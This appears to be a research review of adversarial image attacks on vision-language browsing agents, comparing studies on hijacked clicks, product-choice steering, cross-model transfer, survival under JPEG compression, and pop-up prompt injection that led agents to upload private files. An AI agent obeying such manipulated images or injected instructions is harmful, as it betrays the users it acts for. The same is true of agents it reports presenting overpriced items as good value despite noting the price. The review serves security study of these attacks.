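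The rebuilt *WebInject* did far worse than the original, although it could still alter the whole screen. Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL appear in both studies, and in the original each wrote the attacker's action at least 96% of the time. Some of the gap may come from the rebuilding, and some from SeeAct, whose model has to produce a sentence and then an element, whereas the original needed only a click at given coordinates. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how well the attack would work on another agent.

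*MIRAGE* shows that a picture doesn't need to fill the screen to take over the agent's next action. Dai and colleagues made each picture for the same screenshot, request and action that they tested it on, so the tests provide little evidence about whether one picture could do this to many users. They also used saved screenshots, so the tests didn't include a website processing an upload, a browser displaying the result, or a click leading to a new page.

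The pictures also changed more than the perturbation budget implies, because an image generator redrew the region and the limit of 16/255 applied only to changes added on top. To test whether people would notice, the researchers showed 30 participants pairs of screenshots, one from *MIRAGE* and one from another attack, and asked which looked malicious. The published breakdown adds up to 22 choices of the *MIRAGE* screenshot in 300 comparisons, but the paper's text gives a total of 8. Either number would mean that the pictures are less conspicuous than fake pop-ups or visible noise across the page. But choosing the worse of two screenshots is different from glancing at a single page, and the researchers found that the changes could be easy to see on a pale, plain background.

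### How much could change before the images failed?

Aichberger and colleagues also took the images they had made for many screens and tested them with different agent software and at later points in a task.

The researchers first replaced the software that detects and numbers the elements on the screen, which changed both the boxes on the screenshot and the list in the model's text. On new requests and screens at temperature 0, the two wallpapers' success rates fell from 100% to 59% and 40%. One social media post's rate fell to 62%, while the other post still worked in 98% of cases. At temperature 1, the four images' success rates ranged from 24% to 71%. The images could therefore work with software they weren't designed for, but much less predictably.

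In the test of later steps, the agent started from an empty desktop with a request to summarise the latest posts on a social media site. On new screens, the two posts succeeded in 67% and 42% of cases at temperature 0, with wide variation between runs, and in 45% and 38% at temperature 1. The temperature 1 figures matter less because the agent failed to reach the site in four out of five runs at that setting. People who want an agent that works would choose a lower temperature, at which the attack also generally succeeds more often.

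Dai and colleagues kept every screenshot at one resolution. They report that their attack works less well at other resolutions, but they give no figures.

Position had the most drastic effect. Liu and colleagues tested one of their images in its intended place and in eight places around it. The model wrote the attacker's command in 11 of 12 attempts with the image in its intended place, and in none of 96 attempts with it in the other eight. Random patterns did not reliably produce the command, and harmless pictures in the intended place never did, so the effect depended on both the exact pixels and their position. A picture on a project page may stay where its author put it for years, but a product photo often moves, and an image this sensitive to position would then stop working.

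## How often have perturbed images changed which item an agent picks?

In two studies from 2026, agents shown perturbed images picked the attacker's item in 84% and 92% of cases on average. Both studies used open models to which the attackers had full access. Tests on commercial models are fewer and simpler, but some of those models also changed their choice. A seller can win a sale by making the agent prefer their product, without controlling its commands. The agent still searches, compares and pays as usual, and the user gets a product that seems to fit the request.

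The attacker wants something close to what the user wants, so the agent's ordinary skill helps the attack. An agent that has picked the wrong rug only has to finish the purchase it was already making. In *AgentHijack*, by contrast, most of the attacker's commands failed, partly because the agents performed poorly on an unfamiliar task.

The agent might have picked the attacker's item anyway, so a success rate means little without a comparison:

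effect = P(pick | altered photo) − P(pick | original photo)

In a shop with five similar products, an agent picks each one 20% of the time on average, so a success rate of 31% means the attack added about 11 percentage points. If 31% of agents opened a web address chosen by an attacker, nearly all of that would be due to the attack, because the agents would have no other reason to go there.

### How much of the 67% came from captions?

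In the best-known result, Wu and colleagues altered one picture covering less than 5% of the page and achieved the attacker's goal in up to 67% of cases. They wrote 200 tasks for the three websites in *VisualWebArena*: a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. The attacker was an ordinary user who could change only a picture in their own post, altering each pixel value by at most 16/256. A program judged each attack by the final state of the website or the agent's answer.

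Only some of the attacker's goals concerned which item the agent picked. In other tasks, the attacker wanted the agent to misreport a fact, upvote a post or leave a comment. The researchers also kept only tasks that a leading agent had completed without an attack. The 67% is therefore the attacker's success rate across all these goals, on tasks that the leading agent could already do.

The agent in the 67% result used GPT-4V and received captions from a separate open model, whose weights the attacker could use. With the newer GPT-4o in its place, the rate fell to 31%. Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without the open captioner:

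| Source of the captions | Captions that served the attacker | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Separate open model | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o itself | 38% | 19% |
| No captions | – | 10% |

The captioner was easy to fool, but GPT-4o often ignored the misleading captions. If all the successful attacks worked through captions, GPT-4o followed about a third of the misleading ones (0.31/0.92 ≈ 0.34) and GPT-4V followed nearly three quarters (0.67/0.92 ≈ 0.73). Wu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give untrusted text lower priority. The gap between the 67% and 31% success rates therefore mostly reflects how the main model treats text, even though the attack altered an image.

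Removing the open captioner removed both the misleading text and the attacker's access to a model's weights. Both contributed to the drop from 31% to 10%, but the test doesn't separate their effects. For the other two set-ups, the researchers had to prepare the pictures on different models and hope the pictures would work on GPT-4o.

### Reflection and tree search

Some agents check their own work. In a reflection agent, an evaluator reviews the whole attempt and, if it judges that the agent has failed, writes a critique for a second try. In a tree-search agent, the main model proposes several actions and a scoring component helps to choose between them. Wu and colleagues added each of these checks to the GPT-4o agent with the open captioner. They varied which parts of the agent received the misleading captions:

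| Agent | Main model only | Checking component only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 31% | – | – |
| Reflection | 25% | 8% | 36% |
| Tree search | 26% | 8% | 38% |

The checks helped when they received accurate captions but did harm when they received misleading ones. The evaluator accepted more of the actions that served the attacker, rejected some good attempts, and wrote critiques that pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal. A tree-search agent also considers actions that the main model rates as unlikely, and a scoring component given a misleading caption could score one of these highly.

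On a real page, a checking component would normally see the same image as the main model, so the last column is more realistic. The differences are modest, since five percentage points is only ten of the 200 tasks, but they suggest that a checker that sees the same manipulated image offers poor protection.

### One product among five

Seip and Hein studied which item the model chose when there was no captioner. They tested PRAC, their attack on the model's attention, in a mock clothing shop with five items. The attacker knew the shop's general layout.

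They tested each altered photo in 25 product grids, five for each position, with competitors they had not used to prepare it. The model also received the record of the agent's steps from an empty browser to the shop. A choice counted as a success if the model named the attacker's product or gave coordinates inside its area of the screen. These rates therefore measure selections, not completed purchases.

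The agents selected the attacker's product in 83.7% of cases on average when its photo was perturbed, compared with 20.7% when the photo was unaltered. Although the second figure is close to chance, the agents strongly and consistently favoured some products and avoided others. Kimi-VL also tended to pick whichever product came first in the grid, but the attack overcame this tendency.

Seip and Hein repeated the test on an imitation booking site with eight listings, where chance would be 12.5%. The table gives the share of cases in which each model selected the attacker's item, averaged over different sets of operating instructions:

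| Model | Shop, original photo | Shop, altered photo | Booking site, original photo | Booking site, altered photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 20.3% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 89.4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 22.9% | 79.3% | 9.8% | 25.5% |
| Kimi-VL | 19.0% | 97.7% | 13.9% | 54.1% |
| EvoCUA | 20.8% | 69.1% | 12.4% | 33.0% |

On the booking site, the average fell to 50.5%. The altered photo took up less of the screen and could appear in more places, and each listing gave a rating, a price and a room type that the agent could weigh against the picture. The attack worked as well on Qwen3-VL as before but mostly failed on GLM-4.6V. A high rate in one shop therefore only weakly predicts the same model's rate on another kind of site.

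The attack still worked when the agent's instructions changed. The researchers prepared the photos with one set of operating instructions and tested them with four others adapted from existing agent software, two of which made the agent act without writing out its reasoning. Rewording the user's request changed the results by about one percentage point at most. Asking the agent to reflect cut the rate for Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 66.6% but left the rate for GLM-4.6V almost unchanged.

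Seip and Hein name access to the model as their main limitation. They needed the weights of the agent's model or of the model it came from, and their photos had little effect on the two commercial models they tried.

### Real shopping and booking sites

In the largest test, Han and colleagues ran WebMirage on 1,710 tasks across 13 public websites, including Amazon, Walmart, Airbnb and the care-services site Care.com, and on another 540 tasks in the *VisualWebArena* shop. On the public sites, a controlled browser replaced one existing picture with its altered version. Nobody else could see the altered picture, and the websites could not compress or reject it.

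The attacker's budget was 16/255, twice that of Seip and Hein. The researchers prepared a separate perturbation for each picture and each model, then kept it fixed while the users' requests and the agents' earlier actions changed. An attack succeeded only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item.

| Agent | Clicked on the attacker's item | Clicked on it when it was irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
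| SeeAct | 90.0% | 1.8% |
| WebVoyager | 85.4% | 3.0% |
| *VisualWebArena* agent with accessibility tree | 96.2% | 2.8% |
| *VisualWebArena* agent with numbered marks | 95.8% | 2.1% |

The last column covers moments when the altered picture was on the screen but had nothing to do with the request. Its low rates mean the picture seldom caused a strange click that might have alerted the user. Rewording each request in 30 new ways lowered the average success rate only slightly, from 94.1% to 89.8%.

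When SeeAct continued to the end of the task, 86.9% of runs ended with the outcome the attacker wanted, so about 97% of the wrong picks led to that outcome. Of the 265 runs where a wrong pick did not, 115 stopped at a login requirement, 84 at a pop-up and 41 at a page that failed to load. In the other 25, the agent moved away from the attacker's item. An agent already logged in to its user's account would not face the login requirement, which was the most common obstacle.

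#### New layouts and competitors

The researchers measured the success rates in the table on page layouts they had used to prepare the images. For SeeAct, they also tested layouts in which the item had moved or had new competitors. Success rates fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points on retail, accommodation and tutoring sites, and by 5.2 to 8.1 points on Care.com. The lowest success rate on a new layout was 60.9%.

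A more controlled test showed larger losses. Han and colleagues took 420 retail tasks in which exactly four products suited the request, and changed the competitors and the position separately:

- With the item in a fixed position, the average success rate was 97.4% when one competitor was new and 91.4% when all three were.
- With the competitors fixed, success fell from 96.8% to 85.6% after three changes of position.
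- When both varied, success after three changes of position was 80.0%.

Position therefore mattered more than the neighbouring products. But 80% is still far above the result in *AgentHijack*, where one image stopped working as soon as it was moved from its intended position.

#### How far do these results extend?

The attacker had the weights of every model tested and the code of every agent. All six models were open, none had more than 34 billion parameters, and most dated from 2023 or 2024. A user's agent today may run on a far more capable model, which might be harder to mislead. But Wu and colleagues found that agents that completed more tasks without an attack generally also achieved the attacker's goal more often, with GPT-4o as the main exception.

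Han and colleagues counted only tasks that the agent had completed without an attack, so the share of all shopping tasks that such an image could divert must be lower than 92%, even if the agent saw the image in every task.

Another weakness of their comparison with one unattacked run is that an agent's choices can vary between runs, so some agents might have switched to the attacker's item by chance. Chance could hardly produce success rates of 85% to 96%, but it may explain part of the much lower rates the same study reports for rival attacks.

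### The size of the picture and the text beside it

The attack succeeded much more often when the altered picture was larger, but a seller cannot choose how large a marketplace displays a photo. Han and colleagues built pages with four pictures of equal size and prepared a new perturbation for each size. The attack succeeded in 62.8% of cases when the altered picture filled 2% of the screen, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. This helps explain the weaker results on Care.com, which shows small photos in crowded lists. Users there also ask for things a picture can't show, such as a babysitter's experience.

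Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simpler test. They put four pictures, one of them altered, on a blank page and asked a model to pick the one that matched a description. The description fitted only what the attacker wanted the model to see in the altered picture. The model picked that picture in 45% of cases when it was a quarter as wide as the page, and in 29% when it was a sixteenth as wide. When the page also included text that correctly described the original picture, these rates fell to 22% and 13%. An accurate product title can evidently counteract some of the alteration's effect, at least when the attacker lacks access to the model.

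### Why do earlier attacks score so low in later studies?

The strongest competing attack in the WebMirage tests, Chameleon, averaged 17.4%. It came from the team that compared two searches for "Apple" on JD.com. In their own tests, Zhang and colleagues tried to make the model write a command that opened one fixed web address. They used imitation pages from six shopping, social media and music sites, and varied the altered picture's position and surroundings. Average success ranged from 16.6% for Qwen2-VL to 50.1% for LLaVA-1.5, with even a trivial difference in the address counted as a failure. In a separate demonstration on a local copy of a music site, an agent asked to open a playlist opened the attacker's page instead.

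Each new study has reported poor results for its predecessors:

| Attack | Result in the original study | Result in a later study |
|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | 75–100% of commands written, on new requests and screens | 5.8–11.1% of commands written (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Wu and colleagues, using captions | 31% and 67% of goals achieved | 8.9–15.6% of clicks (Han and colleagues) |
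| Wu and colleagues, without the open captioner | 10% and 19% of goals achieved | 19.7% of selections, against 20.7% with no attack (Seip and Hein) |
| Chameleon | 16.6–50.1% of commands written | 16.6–18.4% of clicks (Han and colleagues); 31.1% of selections, against 20.7% with no attack (Seip and Hein) |

Both columns can be correct because the later studies changed what the attacks had to do. Chameleon's images had to trigger one fixed command, which works when the target is a web address. Han and colleagues replaced the address with a click on a fixed item number, which fails when the numbering changes. They also cut the perturbation budget from 32/255 to 16/255, and Seip and Hein cut it to 8/255.

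Chameleon also targeted the model's whole reply, not just the command within it. When Han and colleagues gave WebMirage the same target, its average success fell from 91.9% to 70.4%. The harder target therefore explains only part of the gap.

SeeAct and WebVoyager have no separate captioner, which was the easiest target for the attack by Wu and colleagues, so Han and colleagues aimed the attack at the model's written reasons for its choice instead. They prepared each picture on a single screenshot, and the success rate on new layouts was between zero and 5.5%. They kept the captioner in the *VisualWebArena* tests, but the attack still succeeded only about 9% of the time. The main model in those tests was CogVLM, an older open model that may have been less likely than GPT-4V to follow a message in a caption.

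An attack's score also depends on how much effort researchers put into preparing it for the comparison. Seip and Hein gave one competing attack, which directly targeted the model's written reply, most of the same preparation as their own. It reached 61.1%, well below their 83.7% but far above the other image attacks they compared. A low score for an adapted attack is good evidence that it doesn't carry over unchanged to a new task, but much weaker evidence that the underlying approach cannot work there.

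### Have commercial models changed their choices too?

In the tests so far, the attacker's item was usually a reasonable answer to the request. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) tested a case where it was plainly wrong. Qian and Kang used 200 shopping pages, each with a cheap item and an expensive one, and told the agent to buy the cheapest. The attacker altered the expensive item's photo by up to 8/255.

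When the attacker had access to the models, the altered photo made two open agents choose the expensive item in 82% and 79% of cases, compared with 4% for the unaltered photo. For one agent, random changes of the same size raised the rate to only 7%, so the calculated pattern was responsible, not just the loss of picture quality. In 45% of a sample of successful attacks, the agent acknowledged the high price in its written reasoning but still presented the item as good value.

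Photos prepared on open models also affected three commercial models from 2024. GPT-4o chose the expensive item in 41% of cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 39% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 35%, compared with 2% for each without the attack. These tests were much simpler than real shopping. The model saw one screenshot and gave one click position, and the attacker knew the page's layout in advance. Qian and Kang warn against treating the rates as results for a complete agent.

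Real sellers can also rewrite their product descriptions. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could edit only their own listing but could see users' requests and which item the agent chose. They altered the photo and text together and tested agents using GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large on film and shopping choices. On all three models, the combined attack outperformed the earlier attacks they tried. Because the text changed too, this result does not show how much altering the photo alone would have achieved.

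More recent commercial models can misjudge a product from its photo alone. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) showed six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a $50 watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock. All six recommended the G-Shock. When the researchers altered the photo of the cheaper watch to make the models perceive it as a Rolex, all six recommended the cheaper watch instead. To test whether a seller could harm a competitor, they also altered a photo of an Apple Watch by at most 4/255 to make it resemble a toy to the models, and most of the six switched to a Samsung watch.

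These are individual cases with hand-picked pictures, so they don't show how often the attack would succeed in shopping tasks. The researchers also describe weaknesses in their method: prominent text in a picture made the attack harder, the changes could be visible at high resolution, and a model that explained its choice at length sometimes named the product it had mistaken the picture for.

The researchers came closest to testing a working browsing agent in a demonstration with ChatGPT Atlas. They gave it a screenshot of Amazon search results for "smart watch" in which one product photo was an altered picture of a watch made of sweets. Atlas recommended that product and called it "more premium" than the others. Atlas only had to make a recommendation from a prepared screenshot, so the demonstration did not test whether it would find the product on the live site, click on it or pay for it.

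## Would a posted image keep working on other models, after updates and after re-encoding?

A perturbed image usually still works on models closely related to the one used to make it. Most published tests found little or no effect on unrelated models. Re-encoding, in which a website saves an uploaded picture again in a smaller or more compressed form, stopped the attack from working in one study and only weakened it in two others. The researchers simulated this step instead of uploading their images to live sites.

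Shoppers may use agents built on different models, and a developer may replace an agent's model between visits. An image that works across hundreds of requests and page layouts can still fail when the model changes.

### Early failures with chat models

In 2024, attackers seemed unlikely to find images that worked across models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models, including 18 they had built themselves. Their images were jailbreaks, meaning inputs that make a model give harmful answers it would normally refuse. Each image was universal across requests, meaning it worked with many different harmful questions. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how harmful and useful the answers were.

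Every image worked on the model used to prepare it, but had almost no effect on any other model, even one that shared the component that processes pictures or the one that produces text. Images prepared on eight models at once worked on all eight and on none outside the group, and the result was the same for three different groups.

To find out how similar two models had to be, Schaeffer and colleagues turned to near-copies:

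- **Extra training data.** Some models had the same starting point as the source model but had learned from additional data. The image raised their harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source model.
- **Longer training.** The researchers prepared an image on a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later versions of the same model. After three passes through the data, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% that this version scored without an attack.
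- **A different training procedure.** One model had the same components as the source model, but its developers had trained it in two stages instead of one. The image did not transfer to it at all.

Preparing an image on eight near-copies of a target gave much better results. The image worked almost as well on the target as on the near-copies, except when the target was the two-stage model. An attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial model, but might have several versions of an open one.

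Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to find transferable images despite serious effort, but they do not claim that such images are impossible. Their result was surprising because perturbations often transfer between image classifiers, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2016. According to Aichberger and colleagues, another 2024 study, by Rando and colleagues, found the same limitation in models that merge pictures and text early in processing.

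None of this involved agents. A small shift in the model's output could be enough to change which of several similar products a shopping agent picks, but not enough for a jailbreak, which has to overcome the model's training to refuse and then produce a useful harmful answer.

### Tests on unrelated agents

The agent studies mostly found the same pattern. Aichberger and colleagues prepared an image on three Llama models, and it never worked on a fourth, although it slightly raised the probability of the attacker's command. The fourth was a 90-billion-parameter model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. One of the original three was the same model after that training, so a difference in training was enough to stop the image from working, as with the two-stage model.

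Seip and Hein tested whether one photo could change the choices of commercial models. They prepared each photo on three open models together, then showed it to two commercial models in their five-product clothing shop, using three types of operating instructions. The ranges cover all three:

| Model | Picked the product with its original photo | Picked it with the altered photo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 21.0–23.7% | 24.5–25.0% |
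| GPT-5.4-nano | 20.5–23.5% | 17.6–19.1% |

The altered photo gained the attacker at most four percentage points on the Gemini model and lost a few on the GPT model. Seip and Hein chose these models because they were among the smallest available, and so probably closest in size to the open models used to prepare the photos. The test therefore provides little evidence about larger commercial models.

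Han and colleagues measured transfer by the click that the browser executed. They prepared images on one model and tested them, unchanged, on others:

| Image prepared on | Tested on | Clicks on the attacker's item |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | CogAgent | 93.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 92.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 89.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | 88.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VILA | 82.0% |
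| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | 81.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | 15% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | 4.5% |

The models in each of the first six pairs are closely related and largely share the component that processes images and the way the software prepares them. Each of the last four pairs combines models from different families. No pair had a success rate between 24% and 81%, so in these tests an image either mostly worked or mostly failed.

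The images made the attacker's command more likely in all the models, including the unrelated ones. Han and colleagues scored how unlikely each model was to produce the command, and the altered picture lowered this score by 32% to 70% in other families, compared with 66% to 93% in close relatives. In other families, however, the command usually remained less likely than a different choice. Some of the successes in those families may also be ordinary variation between runs.

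An attacker who posts an image on a public site cannot choose which agents see it. The overall success rate therefore depends on how common each model is:

overall rate = sum over models of (share of agents using the model × success rate on that model)

As a made-up example, suppose a tenth of the agents that see an image run on close relatives of the source model. At the average success rates in the table, about 88% for relatives and 15% for other families, the overall rate would be about 23%. If the image had no effect outside the family, as with the commercial models in Seip and Hein's test, the overall rate would be about 9%. A success rate above 90% on one model can therefore fall a long way when many kinds of agent visit the same page.

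### Model updates and products built on open models

Close relatives matter because companies often build agents by fine-tuning an open model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. An attacker could prepare an image on the public model without access to the company's version. Seip and Hein tested this with four fine-tuned models made by other developers. The two figures in each cell are for instructions that asked the agent to write out its reasoning and instructions that asked only for an action:

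| Fine-tuned model | Built on | Success on the original model | Success on the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | Qwen3-VL | 94.4% / 80.8% | 93.3% / 80.0% |
| SEA-LION-VL | Qwen3-VL | 94.4% / 80.8% | 94.0% / 82.0% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Qwen3-VL | 94.4% / 80.8% | 57.8% / 35.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-FDM | GLM-4.6V | 78.8% / 78.1% | 79.2% / 80.7% |

Three of the four fine-tuned models were as vulnerable as the originals. Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2 was much less so, though the attacker's product still did better than the 20% expected by chance. Seip and Hein suggest that how much the attack weakens depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model. They do not measure that change, so a company can't use their result to predict whether its own version would be safe.

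An attacker might not know which open model a visitor's agent is based on. When Seip and Hein prepared one photo for Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL together, its success rate on each was 5 to 24 percentage points lower than that of a photo made for that model alone. The combined photo still succeeded in about 89% of cases on SEA-LION-VL, which was not used to prepare it, when the agent wrote out its reasoning. One image can therefore work on several open model families and some of the products built on them, though less reliably.

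Upgrades are a harder test of persistence, because a company may change a model's training data, training method and structure all at once. The clearest version upgrade in Han and colleagues' table is from Phi-3 Vision to Phi-3.5 Vision, where images still worked in 88.3% of cases. This seems to conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that further training gradually made images useless, but the two studies tested different models and had different goals. Han and colleagues' images had to make an agent choose an item from a short list, while Schaeffer and colleagues' had to make a chat model give a harmful answer. Neither study followed one image through several years of a commercial product's updates.

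A larger redesign could affect even the method used to prepare the images. Qwen3.5, a later model from the same family as Qwen3-VL, replaced three quarters of the layers that Seip and Hein's method targets with a different type. They prepared new photos using only the remaining layers, and the agent picked the attacker's product in about 67% of cases, compared with about 24% for the unmodified photos. The newer design was still vulnerable to an attacker with full access. Because the photos were new, the result doesn't show whether photos posted when Qwen3-VL was current would have kept working.

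### Claims of wider transfer

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, February 2026) reports an image, prepared using only one model, that works across many harmful requests and transfers to other models. This result challenges the view that images rarely transfer between model families. The tests covered six open models from several families and three small commercial ones (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). On models not used in the preparation, the average success rate was reportedly much higher than that of earlier methods of the same type.

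Cui and colleagues argue that earlier images failed to transfer because they were overfitted to one model, and that requiring the model to produce an exact sequence of words made this worse. If they are right, the 2024 failures were partly due to the method, and later attackers may do better.

The study tested chat models, not agents, on collections of harmful requests, and it did not hide its pattern in an ordinary product photo. The method tends to produce sturdy, recognisable shapes such as letters, so a shopper might well notice the image. The result shows that some images can transfer between model families for some goals, but a seller's photo would also have to look normal and lead an agent to a particular choice.

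The best evidence that these images transfer to commercial models in shopping comes from the simpler tests of product choice. Qian and Kang's photos, prepared on open models, made three commercial models from 2024 choose an overpriced item in more than a third of cases. The altered watch photos also changed the recommendations of newer models, but only in hand-picked examples. Seip and Hein's photos, however, failed on GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is hard to explain unless the type of change matters.

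How an image manipulates a model may well affect whether it works on other models. The watch photos changed what the product appeared to be, and different models have to recognise many of the same things. Seip and Hein's photos redirected attention inside particular open models, and they point out that their method could not target the attention of a commercial model whose structure they did not know. This would explain the difference in results, but no study has compared the two kinds of image on the same commercial models, with the same products and perturbation budget.

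### What shrinking and compression do

JPEG, a common format for photos, saves space by discarding detail. It divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Suppose it rounds to the nearest 10 and a pattern in the original photo has a strength of 42. If the attacker's changes raise the strength to 44, both versions round to 40, and this part of the perturbation disappears. If the changes raise it to 58, it rounds to 60, and this part of the perturbation survives.

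This makes re-encoding a bigger obstacle for subtle images than for conspicuous ones. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimated how many of these values rounding would restore to those of the original picture. On shop pages, the agent made somewhat more correct choices after JPEG compression when the estimate was higher. The correlation was only 0.26, so rounding explains at most part of JPEG's effect on a perturbation.

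Lin and colleagues also simulated how a shop might process an uploaded photo. They built pages with five product cards and a search box naming the product the user wanted. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product and succeeded if the agent, which ran on Qwen3-VL, chose that product. The researchers then shrank the altered photo by half, compressed it as a JPEG at quality 75 out of 100, and enlarged it to its original size.

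The attack succeeded on 37 of 60 pages before this processing (62%, 95% confidence interval 49–73%) and on 31 afterwards (52%, 39–64%). The test therefore shows that perturbations can survive shrinking and compression, but 60 pages are too few to measure the loss precisely.

The attacker had the advantage of a large perturbation budget, 64/255, which is four times the 16/255 common in agent studies. In a separate check, two people identified the products in altered photos at least as accurately as in clean ones, but Lin and colleagues themselves class changes of this size as perceptible. A shopper would still recognize the product for sale but might notice something wrong with the picture.

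The researchers had also prepared the images to withstand this sort of processing. They made the images for the same model that viewed them, so the 31 successes do not reflect any drop in effectiveness that switching models might cause.

Seip and Hein tested subtler images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale and saving the photos in a format that keeps every value exactly. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut average success across four models from about 87% to 23%, close to the 21% for unaltered photos. Even at quality 90, which discards less detail, success fell to 28%. The compression changed some pixel values by around 100 steps, far more than the attacker's limit of 8. When the researchers accounted for compression while preparing the photos, average success at quality 75 recovered to 41%.

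WebMirage was much less sensitive. Han and colleagues found that, at a budget of 16/255, compression at the same quality reduced its average success only from 91.9% to 75.2%. The larger budget probably helped, but the models, page designs and ways of preparing the images also differed. The result suggests that an image can survive compression with a budget smaller than 64/255, although this test did not include shrinking the image.

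The size of a change to an adversarial image does not reliably predict whether the attack will still work. When Seip and Hein darkened their photos by 15 steps, the attack's success rate fell by no more than 4.5 percentage points on any model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the smaller colour shifts that a computer makes for its monitor reduced success to zero when the attacker had not allowed for them. A likely reason is that uniform darkening preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels, while a colour conversion shifts some values more than others. An attacker therefore has to allow for the specific changes an image undergoes between being uploaded and reaching the model.

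A real marketplace may crop a photo, convert its format or store it in several sizes, and the agent's software may resize the screenshot again. Han and colleagues did not upload their images because real shoppers and sellers could have been exposed to them, so their main success rates rest on the assumption that the marketplace leaves every pixel of the attacker's file unchanged.

### Can the effect outlast the page?

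An agent carries information from one page to the next, so an image might still influence it after leaving the screen. There is good evidence that this happens within a single task. In the WebMirage tests by Han and colleagues, SeeAct moved away from the attacker's item after only about one in 300 wrong picks. But this can happen without the pixels having a lasting effect. Once the agent has opened a product's page, its record shows that it has already chosen, and its next step is to buy.

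Memory that carries over to later tasks would be more worrying, because seeing an image once could then influence an agent many times. Aichberger and colleagues tested a Windows agent that could write notes to itself and read them at later steps. They checked whether existing memory would interfere with an image the agent met late in a task, but not whether the image could add something to memory that would steer the agent later.

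Aichberger and colleagues also suggest that an image could send an agent to a malicious website, where it might face further attacks. The effect would then outlast the first page without relying on the agent's memory, but they left this for future work.

The evidence that images work through long-term memory is thin and indirect. The instructions that Bagdasaryan and colleagues injected through images lasted only for one conversation. Aichberger and colleagues point to *AgentPoison* (2024), in which Chen and colleagues corrupted an agent's long-term memory or knowledge base, but that attack placed text directly in the store. To do the same with a posted picture, an attacker would need the agent to view the image, save a harmful note because of it, and retrieve that note during a later task. Han and colleagues did not test that sequence, nor did Seip and Hein or Aichberger and colleagues.

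## How do perturbed images compare with written instructions?

Written instructions are currently the greater threat to browsing agents. An attacker can write them without access to any model's weights. Researchers have recently used them to make leading commercial models carry out exact commands, something perturbed images have rarely done. Scammers have also begun to put written instructions on live websites. But a person is less likely to notice a perturbed image, and it can change which product an agent prefers without containing any instruction.

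### Pop-ups and messages on the page

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) tested agents with pop-ups that most people would have ignored. The pop-ups appeared during easy tasks in *VisualWebArena* and in OSWorld, a test environment for desktop software. The agents ran on five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, they clicked on the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared, and they completed about half as many tasks as they did without pop-ups. The clicks led nowhere, so the study doesn't show what harm a real attack would have caused.

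The 86% also depends on an attacker who knows what the user asked for, because each pop-up mentioned the user's task. Someone who posts one pop-up for every visitor doesn't know this. The researchers therefore tried two substitutes, a guess at the request based on the rest of the screen and a fake virus warning:

| Test | Pop-up mentions the real request | Pop-up mentions a guess | Fake virus warning |
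|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, screenshot only (GPT-4 Turbo) | 93.3% | 53.9% | 90.0% |
| OSWorld, numbered marks and text outline (GPT-4 Turbo) | 91.8% | 34.4% | 58.3% |
| *VisualWebArena*, numbered marks and text outline (GPT-4o) | 62.1% | 8.0% | 1.1% |

Of the three, only the virus warning stays the same whatever the user wants. It worked nine times in ten on one agent but almost never on another, so written attacks are not always universal either. The researchers suspect that safety training on text helped protect the agents that received the warning in both the text outline and the picture.

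In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) checked whether agents went beyond clicking on a pop-up and finished the attacker's task, such as uploading a private file. They built 306 test pages imitating Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email inbox. They placed visible instructions in pop-ups, chat messages or emails, and assumed the attacker knew neither the user's request nor the agent's design. Three language models judged each run by majority vote, and their verdicts on whether the agent had finished the task matched human judgements 95% of the time.

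The table shows the share of cases in which the agent completed the attacker's task. Browser-Use is an open-source browsing agent, and Anthropic's software operates a whole computer.

| Agent and model | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Browser-Use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
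| Anthropic's software, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
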